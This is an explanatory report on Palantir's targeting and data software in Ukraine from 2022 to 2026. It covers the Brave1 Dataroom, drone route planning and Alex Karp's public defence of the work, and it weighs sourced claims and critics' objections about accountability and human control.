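# Palantir's targeting software in Ukraine and Alex Karp's public defence of it

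## Palantir's work in Ukraine from 2022 to 2026

Palantir Technologies is an American software company. Its products combine data that an organisation holds in separate places, such as reports, images, sensor readings and registers, so that staff can search it together and act on it. Its customers include armies, intelligence services, police forces, health services and private companies. Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Palantir has also supplied the Ukrainian state, and some of its software helps the armed forces find and strike Russian targets. Alex Karp, the chief executive, has gone further, saying that the company is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine".

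Karp, the investor Peter Thiel and several others founded Palantir in 2003. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital fund, was an early backer. dev.ua's Ukrainian profile of the company, *PayPal billionaire, secret service money and AI training grounds*, says this connection led to the intelligence work on which Palantir refined Gotham, its main platform for defence and intelligence users. Gotham combines data from many sources in a single view, and Foundry is its counterpart for businesses and civilian ministries. Defense News' *Ousted Ukrainian defense chief lands Palantir CEO as first investor* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company was valued at more than $440 billion and roughly half of its revenue came from US government contracts.

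MetaConstellation was the first Palantir product that Ukrainian officials learned. Hundreds of commercial satellites photograph the earth every day, and the software shows which of them can observe a particular place, such as a railway junction. It also requests their images and helps to analyse them. Some of these are synthetic aperture radar images, which can be taken through cloud. Users can combine the results with drone footage, informants' reports and classified data from allied governments.

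### How the work began

Early on 1 June 2022, Karp walked across the border from Poland with five colleagues, and armed guards drove them to Kyiv. Bergengruen's (2024) cover story for Time, *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, describes the journey and the meeting the next day in the bunker of the presidential palace. President Volodymyr Zelensky received Karp there with Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation and later the official most closely tied to the company. In its readout, the office of the President of Ukraine (2022) called Karp the first head of a large Western corporation to visit Kyiv since the invasion, and said he had offered to open an office in Ukraine and develop products with Ukrainian specialists. Fedorov was more direct about the purpose, tweeting that the two sides had "agreed on office opening and digital support of Army" (quoted in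 The Hill, *Palantir CEO travels to Ukraine for Zelensky meeting*).

Accounts differ on which side was persuading the other. Bergengruen describes Karp making large promises to Ukrainians who were unsure what to make of him. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, told The Times of London that Zelensky invited the company and "made a very compelling pitch" (Grylls, 2024). *Ukraine's secret weapon*, the article containing that interview, also says that Palantir was already helping Ukraine before the June meeting, after an introduction from Western allies. BNN Bloomberg (2023) likewise dates the company's operations in Ukraine to a few weeks after the war began, whereas Bergengruen writes that its work with the government started in the summer. Neither Grylls nor BNN Bloomberg says what the early help consisted of. It is therefore safest to treat the June meeting as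 the point when the relationship became public and official, after an unknown amount of earlier work.

### Who pays, and how many people are involved

Palantir gave Ukraine its software free of charge. Bergengruen reported in February 2024 that Ukraine had still paid nothing, although the company's earnings data indicated that partner countries had contributed tens of millions to offset the cost. Grylls reported in March 2024 that Palantir worked pro bono at first and that the West began to subsidise it in 2023. Neither journalist named the paying countries or separated military funding from civilian funding. The evidence for 2026 is even more limited. The dev.ua profile says that the education ministry uses Palantir's tools free of charge, but it gives no terms for the armed forces.

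No contract for the military work appears to be public. The official announcements of 2026 name partners and aims but not prices, and the press accounts do not quote any agreement. It is therefore unclear, among other things, whether Palantir may withdraw its software, who owns the improvements Ukrainians make to it, and what duties the company's engineers have once a military unit is using it in operations.

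Palantir had fewer than a dozen local employees in Ukraine at journalists' last count, reported by Bergengruen. They worked directly with Ukrainian officials, mostly from co-working spaces in Kyiv. When Bergengruen visited in October 2023, three men with close-cropped hair and cargo pants met Palantir staff in a room booked under a false name. Executives visited from abroad, and Mosley was on his sixteenth visit when Grylls met him. By early 2024, more than half a dozen Ukrainian agencies had the software, including the ministries of defence, economy and education. Grylls reported that more than a thousand members of the armed forces were using it in brigade headquarters across the country.

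A team of that size cannot operate the software for a thousand soldiers, so Ukrainians must do most of the daily work on it. According to Bergengruen, the local engineers' job was to adapt the software to the war and to act as go-betweens with a slow-moving bureaucracy, which involved Palantir more closely than selling a finished product would have. One engineer, who had left a large American technology company to join Palantir in Kyiv, compared the atmosphere to that of a start-up where people see what they can do with two old cameras and a drone.

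The figures need some caution because Grylls gives no source for the thousand users, and a user count does not show how often people open the program or what they decide with it. Both journalists also depended on the company for much of what they saw. Bergengruen travelled from Krakow with a Palantir employee and watched a Palantir engineer demonstrate the software, and Grylls relied heavily on Mosley. The staff and user numbers date from early 2024, and the later coverage does not update them.

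### The civilian projects

Part of Palantir's work in Ukraine has no direct connection with the fighting. A memorandum that Palantir and the Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in May 2023 covered the cataloguing of damaged buildings and the planning of reconstruction, alongside support for defence. Other ministries followed with projects of their own:

- **Mine clearance.** The economy ministry uses the software to decide where clearing mines would do most good. According to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine, the data include the economic value of farmland, surveys of contaminated areas and the condition of equipment. The minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, told Bergengruen that the aim was to bring 80% of contaminated land back into use within ten years.
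- **Schools.** An agreement with the education ministry, initially for twelve months, was meant to direct money for school bomb shelters to where it would help most. Palantir gave the goal as safe access to a school for 300,000 more pupils.
- **War crimes.** Prosecutors use the software to link allegations to satellite images, troop movements and material from social media. When the company announced this work, Prosecutor-General Andriy Kostin had registered more than 78,000 war crimes, as FedScoop's *Palantir to help Ukraine process data in war crimes investigations* reported; by March 2024 Grylls gave the number as 124,000.
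- **Regional planning.** In 2026 the ministry responsible for reconstruction signed a memorandum on measuring how well regions could withstand attacks and breakdowns. The work was to begin, dev.ua reported, with a pilot in two regions.

Because of these projects, an observer can infer little about how close someone's work is to combat from their employment at Palantir in Kyiv. An engineer may spend the week on bomb shelters or on analysing radar images, and the published accounts do not describe how the small local team divides its time. But Mosley told Grylls that "the core of it is still the military work."

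### The Brave1 Dataroom

Until January 2026, Palantir had mainly supplied software that Ukrainian officials and officers used to analyse data. On 20 January, the Ministry of Digital Transformation announced the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies use battlefield data to train their own AI models. Palantir is a partner in the Dataroom, along with the defence and digital ministries, the armed forces and a military intelligence research institute. Brave1 is a government platform, set up in 2023, through which inventors and defence companies bring new technology to the armed forces.

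Soldiers collect images and sensor recordings at the front, which are turned into structured sets of visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. Palantir provides the platform that combines the data, puts them in a common format and removes identifying details, according to dev.ua. A Ukrainian developer who passes a security check can then train a model to recognise a drone in the images, test it on examples it has not been trained on and eventually build it into an interceptor, a cheap drone that destroys other drones in the air. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's launch announcement, *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, lists autonomous detection and interception of aerial threats as the first priority. *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*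 (Hubina, 2026) reports a digital ministry statement about systems that detect and intercept Russian assets "without human intervention".

Palantir is less directly involved in this arrangement than in its earlier work, because other companies make the models and weapons used in each interception. But the platform is meant to help build weapons that choose and destroy targets by themselves, even if the targets in this first phase are uncrewed.

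Fedorov, by then defence minister, signed the Dataroom agreement in front of Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist who had travelled to Kyiv with Mosley. The newspaper paid its own share of the trip. In his column, *Ukraine, Palantir Partner On "Unconquerable" War-Changing AI Air Defense* (2026), Ignatius predicted that AI would forecast Russian attacks and guide interceptors to meet them. He wrote that, if all went to plan, Ukraine would have the framework of a nationwide system within six months.

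The results the government has published are more modest. In May 2026 Fedorov wrote that more than 100 companies were training over 80 models to detect and intercept aerial targets in difficult conditions, according to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv*. Since there are fewer models than companies, some firms presumably share a model or had yet to begin one. The figure also counts models in training, which may not be in use. A later update, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, says that real data have made recognition much more accurate, but gives no figures. It also mentions a company in the Brave1 programme whose technology can automate 95% of the interception process, but does not say whether that company used the Dataroom.

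### Karp's return and Fedorov's departure

Karp returned to Kyiv on 12 May 2026 and met Zelensky and Fedorov again. Fedorov said Ukraine and Palantir had together built the Dataroom, a system for analysing Russian air attacks in detail, and AI tools that process large volumes of intelligence. He said Palantir's technology was also used to plan deep strikes, which hit targets inside Russia, far behind the front.

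The visit produced far fewer new commitments. The President of Ukraine's *President Met with CEO of Palantir* (2026) says the two sides agreed that their teams would stay in touch. The Ukrainian defence ministry's readout, *AI and Ukraine's defence strategy*, says they "may jointly develop" new technology. Neither text mentions a signed agreement. Karp had offered Ukraine technology four years earlier, but much of this meeting, as the ministry describes it, consisted of Ukrainians showing him their own products, including AI for detecting Russian targets and a new command tool in Delta, Ukraine's battlefield mapping system.

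Two months later, on 15 July, Zelensky dismissed Fedorov as minister. The dismissal set off weeks of street protests, and parliament approved a successor, Yevhenii Khmara, on 19 August. Euromaidan Press' *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing* (2026) reports that on 1 September Fedorov announced a new defence-technology company with Karp as its first major investor. Fedorov told reporters that Karp had telephoned soon after the dismissal to suggest that they "do something together". The announcement named Karp, not Palantir, as the investor. The deal is still relevant to the evidence, because Fedorov is the source of the most specific official statements about what Palantir does for Ukraine. He made those statements before the investment, but he had worked closely with Karp for years and went into business with him soon afterwards.

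### What each side gains

Ukraine first benefited by saving time. In 2022, at no cost to its own budget, it obtained software that the American security services had spent years funding and testing. Fedorov and his deputies soon wanted more than donations. They invited foreign companies to test new technology in the war, hoping to build a domestic industry that would outlast it. As that industry grew, the government became choosier about whom it let near the front. A senior Palantir executive told Bergengruen that officials' message had changed to "you're lucky to be here".

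Palantir gains a showcase from its work in Ukraine and, perhaps more usefully, practice. In Scroll.media's *Ukraine has been the R&D lab for AI in a military context*, Mosley described the country as the research laboratory for military AI, saying that nobody knows whether a system works until it has been on a battlefield. Karp has acknowledged that Palantir and Ukrainians learn from each other. In *Palantir's AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*, an interview with the state-linked Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, he said that Ukrainians take things Palantir built, make them far more useful and then show the world how they work, for commercial customers as well as governments. The financial benefit is harder to measure. Bergengruen noted that in January 2024 the White House invited Palantir and other companies to discuss technology used against Russia, and that Israel's defence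 ministry signed a deal with Palantir the same month. Sales have grown fast since, but nothing published separates the effect of Ukraine from other sources of demand.

The work in Ukraine has also become somewhat less effective as advertising in the United States, Palantir's home market. By November 2026 Mosley was saying that support for Ukraine had become controversial there, according to *$400 billion US tech giant helping Ukraine is now facing backlash* (Mukhina, 2026). Ukraine also runs a political risk. *Ukrainian ex-defense minister launches Palantir-backed military tech firm* (Gonzalez, 2026) points out that Fedorov's new company could annoy the European governments that back Kyiv, because Ukrainian expertise would probably go to American firms instead.

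The more lasting worry in Kyiv is about the data. No other country can offer footage of thousands of real attacks, and Ukraine keeps part of it on a platform that runs on a foreign company's software. The dev.ua profile cites Switzerland, whose army gave up on Palantir in December 2025 after an internal report concluded that no technical measure could rule out access by American intelligence agencies. Ukraine has less freedom to refuse because it depends on American support. The defence ministry addresses part of the concern by admitting only Ukrainian developers who have passed a security check, but it did not specify in its announcement what Palantir may see, keep or learn from the data.

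## How the software helps choose targets, and whether it does most of the targeting

A targeting cycle, or kill chain, is the series of steps an army takes to find a target, strike it and check the result. Palantir sells software for every step, and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) notes that the company describes its Gotham software as an "AI-powered kill chain".

Much of the public detail about how this works comes from two demonstrations. Palantir executives arranged the first in Kyiv in December 2022, with Karp's approval. Two Ukrainian officers and a technician showed the columnist David Ignatius the software on a laptop. Ignatius writes in *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine* that he was not in a working operations centre. Palantir gave the second demonstration to a TIME writer at its London office in the summer of 2023. Neither writer watched a real strike, but their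 accounts are detailed enough to follow a target through the cycle.

### One target, step by step

Suppose Russian officers have set up a command post in a village behind the front. Ukrainian staff suspect this but do not know which building it is in.

Users begin by requesting satellite images through MetaConstellation. The software can run recognition algorithms "at the source", in TIME's words, so that users download only the images in which the algorithms have found something. Other material appears on the same map as the satellite images. The officers in Kyiv showed Ignatius the trenches at Bakhmut, thermal images of artillery fire from both sides, and a picture a Ukrainian spy had uploaded of a Russian tank behind a picket fence.

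The software then matches the images with intercepted communications. Intercepts are good evidence of what something is, and satellite images of where it is. For example, radio traffic might reveal that a headquarters is operating somewhere in a district, while an image shows vehicles gathering outside a school. Finding such a match by hand would mean comparing thousands of images with thousands of hours of recordings. A Palantir engineer in London told TIME that this was "not a relevant domain for a human to exist in".

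An algorithm that has learned from earlier examples can then mark the school as a probable command post. TIME's writer thinks the algorithm is hard to deceive because it weighs many indicators at once. But neither visitor reported an error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often it is wrong when it marks a school as a command post.

The software then compares the weapons that have the right range and power, and suggests the best one available. In the Kyiv version, the choice was between a missile, an artillery piece and an armed drone. The user has to confirm the suggestion before anything happens.

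After a strike, a drone films the site and staff record what was hit and how badly it was damaged. The results of this battle damage assessment go back into the system. Palantir told Bergengruen that its models improve with each strike. That is plausible, since each checked strike adds an example with a known answer, but the improvement depends on the accuracy of the check. If staff record a wooden decoy as a destroyed missile launcher, the model learns to identify similar decoys as launchers.

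### The numbers from the demonstrations

Ignatius reported Palantir's estimate that roughly 40 commercial satellites would pass over the Kherson area in 24 hours, or one every 36 minutes on average. Cloud makes some passes useless to ordinary cameras. Palantir normally bought from fewer than a dozen satellite companies, but it could draw on 306 satellites able to focus to 3.3 metres. If that means each pixel covers 3.3 metres of ground, a tank about seven metres long would be two pixels long. An analyst could notice that something had arrived in a field but could hardly say what it was, which is one reason the intercepts and the spy's photograph matter.

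The speed figure comes from London. TIME's writer reported that no more than two or three minutes pass between when the algorithms start looking for a target and the strike, while the older process might take six hours. That would make the new process 120 to 180 times faster.

The two or three minutes, which nobody measured in combat, are better understood as the time the software and its user need to choose a target and a weapon. They cannot cover the whole cycle. They start after the images have arrived, and the wait for the next satellite may be longer than everything that follows. They also cannot include the flight of a long-range weapon. Ukraine was by then firing Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which fly a little below the speed of sound and take about 15 minutes to cover 250 kilometres.

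Even so, saving that time could matter a great deal against some targets. A howitzer may move within minutes of firing, which would make a six-hour-old location useless. Speed matters less against an ammunition depot, which will probably still be there hours later. Saving time also helps only if Ukraine has something to fire, and TIME's writer noted that it still lacked aircraft, long-range missiles and ready access to the most secret intelligence.

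### Two systems on the same platform

The laptop in Kyiv ran the smaller of two systems. According to Ignatius, Ukraine's NATO partners used the same Palantir platform on a far larger scale at a command post outside the country. Partly because of secrecy rules, the Kyiv system had a limited range of sensors and AI tools, some of them Ukrainian. Staff at the allied post could work with highly classified data. They located Russian forces, sent the positions to Ukrainian commanders and later checked whether their intelligence had been right.

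Ignatius thought it "a near certainty" that Ukrainian forces had received locations in this way whenever they hit Russian command posts or supply depots, but he gave no count of such strikes. Fedorov told him that the electronic kill chain had been especially useful in liberating the Kherson, Izium, Kharkiv and Kyiv regions. Russian troops left the Kyiv region about two months before Karp first met Zelensky, so Fedorov was either confirming that Palantir's software was already in use that spring or talking about Ukraine's digital tools and allied intelligence more broadly.

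Some allied intelligence reached Ukraine without going through the allied command post. In CSIS's *Space and Data Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* (2025), a panel discussion at a Washington think tank, David Gauthier described his work in 2022 as director of commercial operations at the American agency that analyses satellite imagery. Its analysts wanted to combine commercial images with secret sources and report to Ukraine through NATO, but Gauthier arranged for the satellite companies to send images directly to Ukrainian forces. Radar images followed after Fedorov appealed for them in early March. Gauthier did not say which software the Ukrainians used to view the images, so some may have ended up in Palantir's.

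### Kropyva and Delta

Ukraine also had its own targeting software. Kropyva dates from 2014, the year of Russia's first invasion. A commander enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the program calculates the direction and distance of fire. TIME's writer compared it to Uber because it assigns each target to the nearest artillery battery or missile launcher. This partly overlaps with what Palantir's software does when it suggests a weapon. If a drone crew spots a howitzer and passes on the coordinates, a battery can fire on it without anyone using Palantir's software.

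In 2022 Fedorov gave Ignatius a list of technology that Ukraine had created by itself. It included Delta, the battlefield mapping system, and eVorog, a chat service through which civilians had by then sent in 453,000 reports. Lindsley, who writes the newsletter Under Fire News, says Delta combines drone, satellite and sensor feeds in one live picture. Lindsley places Palantir's platforms "a tier above" Delta, where staff combine intelligence from every source and run large operations.

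That division is useful but not strict. Palantir's software was in brigade headquarters by 2024, and Delta has been gaining command functions. Benzinga's *Michael Burry Is Using Ukraine's Own Words Against Palantir* reports that in August 2025 Delta became the official platform for exchanging data across all branches of the armed forces. It also reports, second-hand, that Delta has processed targeting data on more than half a million Russian assets. The investor site is a weak source for a military statistic, and it gives no equivalent figure for Palantir.

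### What "most of the targeting" could mean

Karp made his claim on 1 February 2023, at an event Palantir hosted in Palo Alto, California. Dastin (2023) reported it for Reuters, along with a more modest statement from a company spokesperson, who said the software helps Ukraine target tanks and artillery, for instance. Karp did not say what he was counting when he said "most".

Karp may have meant that most Ukrainian strikes involved Palantir's software. Checking this would require a record of which programs staff used for each strike, but the official figures are broken down by branch of the military. In Litnarovych's *Ukraine's USF Say Areas 1,500–2,000 km Inside Russia*, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, credits those forces with roughly a third of all enemy targets destroyed. Any of those drone strikes could have involved Delta, Palantir's software, both or neither.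 InDepthNews calls Karp's claim hard to verify because so many countries and systems contribute to Ukraine's kill chain. This reading of his claim is also the least likely, because much of the fighting in early 2023 was artillery fire along the front, where crews could manage with a drone, a radio and Kropyva.

Perhaps Karp meant that the software found most of the targets. It is hard to say what counts as finding a target when the company owns none of the satellites, drones or intercept stations involved. A spy found the tank behind the picket fence, and the software put the picture on a map where an officer could use it. Palantir has a better claim to having found the command post in the village, which might have stayed hidden if nobody had matched the intercepts with the images. These cases show that the software can find targets, but they don't show that it found most of them.

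Karp's claim is most plausible if he meant the intelligence that allies supplied. Ignatius had described the allied command post less than two months earlier. If its staff were locating most of the headquarters and depots that Ukraine hit with long-range weapons, Palantir's platform was involved in most of the strikes that attracted attention abroad. Even then, "responsible" would overstate the platform's role, because allied analysts did the searching, Ukrainian commanders ordered the attacks, and an unknown share of the images came from direct deliveries of the kind Gauthier arranged.

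American officials disagreed about how much the technology mattered. Bergengruen reported that Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told a defence conference that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much" and that Silicon Valley would try to take credit for the war. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, told Ignatius that determination and the latest technology gave Ukraine "a decisive advantage". LaPlante's remark is sometimes a useful corrective, but it does not refute Karp, because software could help to choose most of the targets in a war whose outcome still depended on the supply of shells. Ukrainian praise is no more precise. Giorgi Tskhakaia, an adviser at the digital ministry, called Palantir's technology a "gamechanger" on the CSIS panel, but he shared the panel with a Palantir executive and used the same word for Starlink.

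By May 2026 Karp was describing the company's part more cautiously, as UNITED24 Media, which interviewed him in Kyiv, pointed out. "Parts of that system are us", he told the outlet, adding that Ukrainians had built a large part of it. However, Litnarovych's *Easy-to-Use, Interactive, Adaptive* (2026), a news report on the same interview, quotes him as saying that he must be "very careful" about the details but that Palantir has a "very large role in a lot of the targeting acquisition".

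Palantir's share of the targeting may have fallen between the two statements, because Ukraine's own systems grew over those three years. Karp may also have claimed less credit out of tact, since he was a guest in Kyiv speaking to a Ukrainian state-linked outlet. Either way, the later statement fits the other evidence better because it allows for the contributions of Delta, Kropyva and the Ukrainian engineers who adapted Palantir's products.

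### Planning strikes inside Russia

The evidence is more specific for long-range strikes. In *Ukraine's long-range drones using Western tech to hit Russia*, Beale and Spencer (2024) reported for the BBC that Palantir first supplied software to make artillery strikes faster and more accurate, and later provided tools for planning long-range drone attacks. British engineers from the company worked with Ukrainian colleagues to design a program that finds the best routes to a target. Ukraine supplies the positions of Russian air defences, identified from commercial satellite images and intercepted signals. The program combines these with data on radars and electronic jammers to make something like a hiking map, with the contours closest together where the defences are heaviest, so that planners can send drones around those areas.

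Small improvements in routing can make a large difference because so few drones arrive. Beale and Spencer were told that Ukraine might send 60 drones at one target and that as few as 10%, or six, might reach it. The BBC gave no figure for the improvement, but if better routes raised the proportion to 20%, for example, 12 would arrive without Ukraine having to build any more drones.

On 31 May 2026, CNN broadcast a report from a unit of HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, that plans drone strikes deep inside Russia. Khomenko summarises what the journalists saw in *Inside Ukraine's Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*. The operators were using a Palantir platform called PRISMA, which combines live battlefield data, flight paths and AI analysis in one picture. It analyses the routes earlier drones took, where Russia intercepted them and which areas Russian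 radars covered, then identifies likely gaps in the defences and calculates other routes. Operators can adjust their plans while an attack is under way.

PRISMA has plenty of data. Naber (2026), in *'This War Has Now Reached Your Homes'*, reported for Politico that Ukraine was launching an average of 200 to 300 drones at Russian territory every night. Each drone that Russia shoots down is evidence of where an air defence is, so the next wave can avoid it, at least until the Russians move the launcher.

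How much of the unit's software comes from Palantir is less certain. Its commander, who uses the call sign Vector, told CNN that his teams work from dozens of locations and can operate thousands of drones at once. prm.ua's *Deep Inside Russia* (2026) translates him as crediting "our own software", whereas thepublic.info's *The Ukrainian armed forces are deploying swarms of drones* has "this software". The first wording could refer to a Ukrainian program that runs alongside PRISMA, and the second to PRISMA itself.

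Most of this concerns how to reach a target, and the choice of target appears to draw on other sources. *U.S., French intelligence lets Ukraine map drone routes into Russia*, in The New Voice of Ukraine, summarises a Financial Times report of July 2026 in which Ukrainian officials said that American and French intelligence had helped them map Russian air defences and find ways past them. Andrii Zahorodniuk, a former defence minister, said the intelligence had also helped drone units "learn where to strike". Ukrainian planners had mapped Russia's energy network to find the equipment that would be hardest to replace. Brovdi said that once a route is open, choosing a target is "a matter of pure mathematics" that weighs production, domestic consumption and exports. The summary does not mention Palantir. The company's software may well process some of this intelligence, since a route planner needs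 to know where the air defences are, but the published accounts link Palantir more firmly to route planning than to the decision to attack a particular refinery.

### Who decides to strike

The sources agree that Ukrainians make the targeting decisions. Palantir told Beale and Spencer that it takes no part in the drone missions, which Ukraine's intelligence agencies coordinate, and that it had helped train more than 1,000 Ukrainians to use its software. According to Bergengruen, the software presents options at the front, and military officials choose whether to strike or pass the position to a commander. Palantir's Louis Mosley compared the arrangement to Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. "You get your best and brightest and put them in uniform in headquarters", he told Grylls. Palantir's strategists in London told TIME that they had no interest in turning the software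 into an autonomous agent. Karp told UNITED24 Media that people must be able to "pull the plug" up to the last moment.

Much of this account comes from Palantir, which has an interest in distancing its engineers from the decision. But the Ukrainian side describes the same arrangement. According to Dastin, Fedorov said at Davos in January 2023 that information on enemy movements went into a system such as Palantir's and that the military then decided what to do.

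It is harder to establish how much the person who confirms a strike decides. In the London version of the cycle, the software marks a target and suggests a weapon to an officer, who can look at the photograph, ask for a drone to fly over the school or refuse to fire. The officer cannot repeat the software's comparison of images and intercepts, because the software exists to do what no person could. If the whole process is to take two or three minutes, there is also little time to send a drone. Neither Ignatius nor TIME's writer describes an officer rejecting a suggestion, though officers had little reason to reject one in a demonstration for a visitor.

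## Karp's case for taking part, and the objections to it

Karp has defended Palantir's work in Ukraine since 2022, in interviews, speeches, a newspaper article and a book. He argues that a country under attack is entitled to the means to defend itself, that superior software deters enemies, that technology companies have a duty to work for Western states, and that people still make the decisions. Only the argument from self-defence depends on the facts of this war, so Karp could use the others to defend selling to almost any Western army.

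### Ukraine's right to defend itself

Karp put this argument most plainly when talking to UNITED24 Media in Kyiv in May 2026. He asked whether the world order was strong enough to protect a sovereign nation that lacked the means to defend itself against larger powers. "The obvious answer is no", he said. If Ukraine has the right to resist the invasion, and needs better technology to hold off a larger army, then a company that supplies the technology is helping it exercise that right.

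This is Karp's best argument, because Ukraine is clearly the country under attack. It does not settle how far outsiders should go, which seemed to worry Karp more at the start. In May 2022, about three weeks before his first trip to Kyiv, he wrote to shareholders that the world was underestimating the threat of nuclear conflict in Eastern Europe. He added that the desire to intervene was understandable but "must be targeted and strategic" (quoted in Fortune, 2022).

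The argument also does little to justify Palantir's other work. "We're involved in almost every conflict in the world", Karp said in the same Kyiv interview, and Palantir's customers in those conflicts can hardly all be resisting a larger invader. Ignatius raised this problem in 2022, when he wrote that people could applaud the use of these tools in "good" wars, but asked about their use in bad ones.

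In an email to Ignatius about the company's critics, Karp said that a decade of Silicon Valley "screaming at us" had not made the world less dangerous, whereas Palantir's products had made America and its allies stronger. That defence depends on whose side a customer is on. It covers Ukraine, which was attacked, but it would also cover an American ally that started a war. Semafor observed in December 2025 that when interviewers ask about Israel or American immigration enforcement, Karp usually talks about protecting borders, the hypocrisy of the far left and his support for Israel. The justice of Ukraine's cause does not justify those contracts, though he may have good arguments for them.

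### Software as a deterrent

In December 2022 Karp compared algorithmic warfare to having "tactical nuclear weapons against an adversary with only conventional ones". He told Ignatius that the public tended to underestimate this, but "our adversaries no longer do". Ignatius added his own conclusion about deterrence, that China should think twice before attacking Taiwan.

Karp returned to the theme in February 2023 in The Hague, at the first international summit on military AI. He said Russia had accomplished soldiers and $65 billion a year to spend but was at "a massive disadvantage" against an enemy that knew how to use digital targeting, according to AI Business' *Palantir CEO*. That July he published an article in the New York Times about what he called an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. *Palantir and the rule of law*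 (Piper, 2025) summarises the article as arguing that AI weapons could be so destructive that the technology industry had a patriotic duty to see that they fell into the right hands. Karp granted that fears about AI were "not unjustified", but warned that hesitating over its military uses "will be punished".

It is much harder to deter an enemy with software than with a nuclear weapon. To be deterred, a government has to know in advance roughly what it would lose by attacking. Governments know what a nuclear weapon does, but the effect of targeting software depends on the satellites, shells and soldiers available, and an enemy may learn how well the software works only once the fighting has begun. Russia has kept fighting for four years since Karp said that adversaries had understood the software's power. An army with only conventional weapons would be unlikely to keep fighting that long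 against an enemy with tactical nuclear weapons. The software may still have discouraged some other attack, such as one on Taiwan, but Karp has offered no evidence that it did.

Rivals can also build similar tools. Karp told the Hague summit that the lesson of Ukraine "is completely understood by China and Russia", as Capelouto (2023) reported in *AI and the military*. If so, they will presumably act on it. In 2022 Ignatius found that Russia's attempts had met little success, partly because its units had trouble sharing data. By December 2026 Karp's view of Russia had become more respectful. He told the Danish newspaper Børsen that the West chronically underestimates Russia's ability to adapt to new military technology, according to Life.ru's *Хроническая недооценка* (2026). Life.ru receives Russian government money and had reason to pick out a compliment, but the remark is still far from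 "a massive disadvantage".

Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, objected more broadly. She told another panel in The Hague that nobody could assume "only good people" would use the technology for defence, and that it could encode the biases that are part of every war.

Karp argues that rivals will build these weapons whatever the West does, so the West has to stay ahead. That is a reasonable argument for an arms programme, but it doesn't support the claim that software prevents wars. The argument also depends on how fast the rivals are moving. Meyer (2023), in *Palantir’s Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*, allowed that China's progress might justify closer ties between the American military and technology companies, but noted that the "knockout evidence isn't public".

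### What technology companies owe the West

Karp was saying this before the invasion. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon AI project after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Before Palantir's shares went on sale in 2020, Karp told investors who disliked its military work to "pick a different company", according to Fortune (2023).

He set out the idea most fully in *The Technological Republic* (2025), a book he wrote with Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs. They argue that Silicon Valley has wasted its talent on photo-sharing apps instead of working for the American government on projects such as military software and medical research. As a result, they say, America and Europe have lost ground to China, and only "a union of the state and the software industry" can win it back.

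Palantir followed the book with a manifesto in April 2026. Its proposals, listed in *Palantir's laboratory* (Events in Ukraine, 2026), include universal military service, the rearmament of Germany and Japan, and AI weapons in place of nuclear deterrence. The blog is hostile to the company, but it makes a fair point about the limits of technology. Ukraine has drafted soldiers more intensively as its cooperation with Palantir has deepened. By calling for universal service, Palantir more or less concedes that software does not replace soldiers.

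This argument has a drawback for Ukraine, because a company that chooses to serve the American state will probably help Ukraine only as long as Washington wants it to. Meyer made a related point in 2023, writing that Donald Trump's first presidency had shown that even Europeans might not always see America as a reliable partner.

Critics of private military technology worry more about the companies. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025), compares Palantir with older arms makers such as Lockheed Martin. Those firms also have shareholders, and states have long depended on them, but a company like Palantir keeps proprietary control of data systems that an army needs to make decisions, so its influence continues after delivery. The study cites the analysts Clay Huffman and Margarita Konaev,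 who fear that such firms could change their political or strategic allegiances if they could make more money elsewhere.

The study gives no example of Palantir doing this in Ukraine, but it describes how Ukraine developed Delta partly to keep control of its own command systems. Delta limits the damage Palantir could do by leaving, but Ukraine would still lose any capabilities Palantir provides that its own software cannot yet replace.

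Karp replied to this kind of worry in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt in May 2026. He said that when Ukrainians work on air defence or targeting, they write and control almost all the code. "We have no access", he said, and "I can't stop them from doing it". If that is accurate, Palantir cannot watch Ukrainian operations or halt one it dislikes. It could presumably still stop repairing and updating its own products, which might matter just as much after a few months. Karp was also trying to persuade Germans that they could buy his software without giving up sovereignty. No contract has been published, so outsiders cannot check his claims.

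### Who answers for a mistake

On 1 February 2023, at the event where he claimed that Palantir was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting, Karp also spoke of "huge ethical issues on the battlefield". He asked "who's responsible?" if an algorithm generates a military decision and it goes wrong, but Dastin reported no answer. Karp asked much the same question two weeks later in The Hague, where he also said that military AI must be explainable.

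He does not seem to have answered the question directly since. He came closest in interviews in May 2026. In Kyiv he insisted that people must be able to shut a system down, and said that it must show "who sees it under what context". In Die Welt he said that the Ukrainians "control that". Together, these remarks imply that Ukraine is responsible, because its officers approve each strike and could refuse.

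That is a good answer for some mistakes. If an officer sees children in front of a building and fires anyway, the software is hardly to blame. But suppose the software has wrongly marked a school as a command post. The officer has a couple of minutes to decide, sees vehicles outside and approves the strike. The officer could have stopped the strike but had no reason to. The error may have come from the examples engineers used to train the model, or from the weight it gives to radio intercepts.

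Bienvenue and colleagues warn that systems of this kind infer from patterns and probabilities without understanding causes, and they doubt that officers can judge such heavily marketed products. A log of who saw what and a model that can explain its output would both help investigators trace an error, but neither would settle whether the officer, the army or the developer should be held responsible. Governments have been slow to make rules on this. Piper points out that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover systems used for national defence.

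### Credit and control

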